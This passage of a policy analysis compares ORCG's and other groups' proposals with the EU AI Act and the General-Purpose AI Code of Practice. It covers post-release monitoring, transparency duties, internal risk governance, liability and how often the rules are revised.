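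Bas and colleagues had found the Parliament's draft weakest on what happens after a model is released. The draft relied heavily on customers following the model's instructions and gave the original developer no specific duties to control access or watch for misuse. In the position paper, Bas proposed gradual release, customer identity checks, usage logs, and plans for restricting or shutting down a model. ORCG later judged that the final Act had improved on many of the weaknesses the article described. The Code requires companies to keep monitoring their models on the market.

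How they should do this was still under discussion in 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office met the Code's signatories on 17 July to discuss how information about real-world use could support this monitoring and complement pre-release tests. Such data can reveal uses that testers did not anticipate, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm, and a company that has released its model openly may have very little of it.

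The public learns much less about models than the AI Office does. The transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced a single standard form for providers to record information about a model. CAIDP complained that the draft obliged providers to disclose only "contact details" to the public. Hugging Face objected to another measure that discouraged companies from sharing evaluations and related research data, although the draft elsewhere acknowledged the value of sharing them.

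The final Code added a conditional duty to publish for the most advanced models. Signatories give the AI Office a full report on each model, normally by the time they release it, including their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They publish summaries of that report and of their general safety framework only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The condition gives companies considerable room to publish little. Defenders of the condition can reply that detailed descriptions of dangerous capabilities and safeguards would help attackers.

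ORCG's proposals were closer to the Code here than to CAIDP's position. They would have given most information to regulators and auditors, and anonymised findings to the public. They differed more from the Code on timing. ORCG wanted frontier models registered three months before sale so that authorities could check them first, but the Code lets providers submit the full report on the day of release.

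### Responsibility inside the company and changes to the rules

The report on Spain recommended assigning internal audits to a separate team that answers to the board of directors. An ordinary compliance check may go through the managers whose product is under review, who have reasons to want a quick release. Bas added in the position paper that the Act could copy the EU's Digital Services Act by making frontier developers appoint staff responsible for compliance.

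The Code has similar requirements but leaves more of the structure to the company. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. For example, a board committee could oversee the risk and an internal audit team could do the independent checks. Companies must give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who raise concerns with the authorities. Companies can adapt these arrangements to their size and the risks involved, which addresses the fair objection that a bank's organisation may have too many roles for a small developer.

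Bas also wanted developers to share legal liability with the companies that modify their models, so that the developers would still have a reason to help when something went wrong. A voluntary code cannot create such liability, and this one contains no provisions meant to do so.

ORCG expected the rules to age quickly. Bas and colleagues pointed out that the Commission's first plans for regulating AI, from 2020, had already proved inadequate for frontier models, and said the final Act would probably become outdated too. They recommended "experimentalist governance", in which authorities treat every rule as provisional and revise it as they learn from using it. The Code partly follows this approach. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of the Code, particularly as technical standards emerge.

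Frequent revision burdens companies because they plan large training runs months ahead. Erben and colleagues faced this problem with the compute threshold. They recommended reviewing it twice a year, but said regulators and the market needed a stable definition of what counts as training compute. Bas and colleagues worried more about whether the institutions would keep up the effort. They thought the Act's ability to adapt would depend heavily on how well those institutions performed. Bas had wanted the AI Office to be an independent body with its own legal personality, partly so it could enforce the Act more effectively. The legislators placed it inside the Commission, but ORCG still welcomed its creation.
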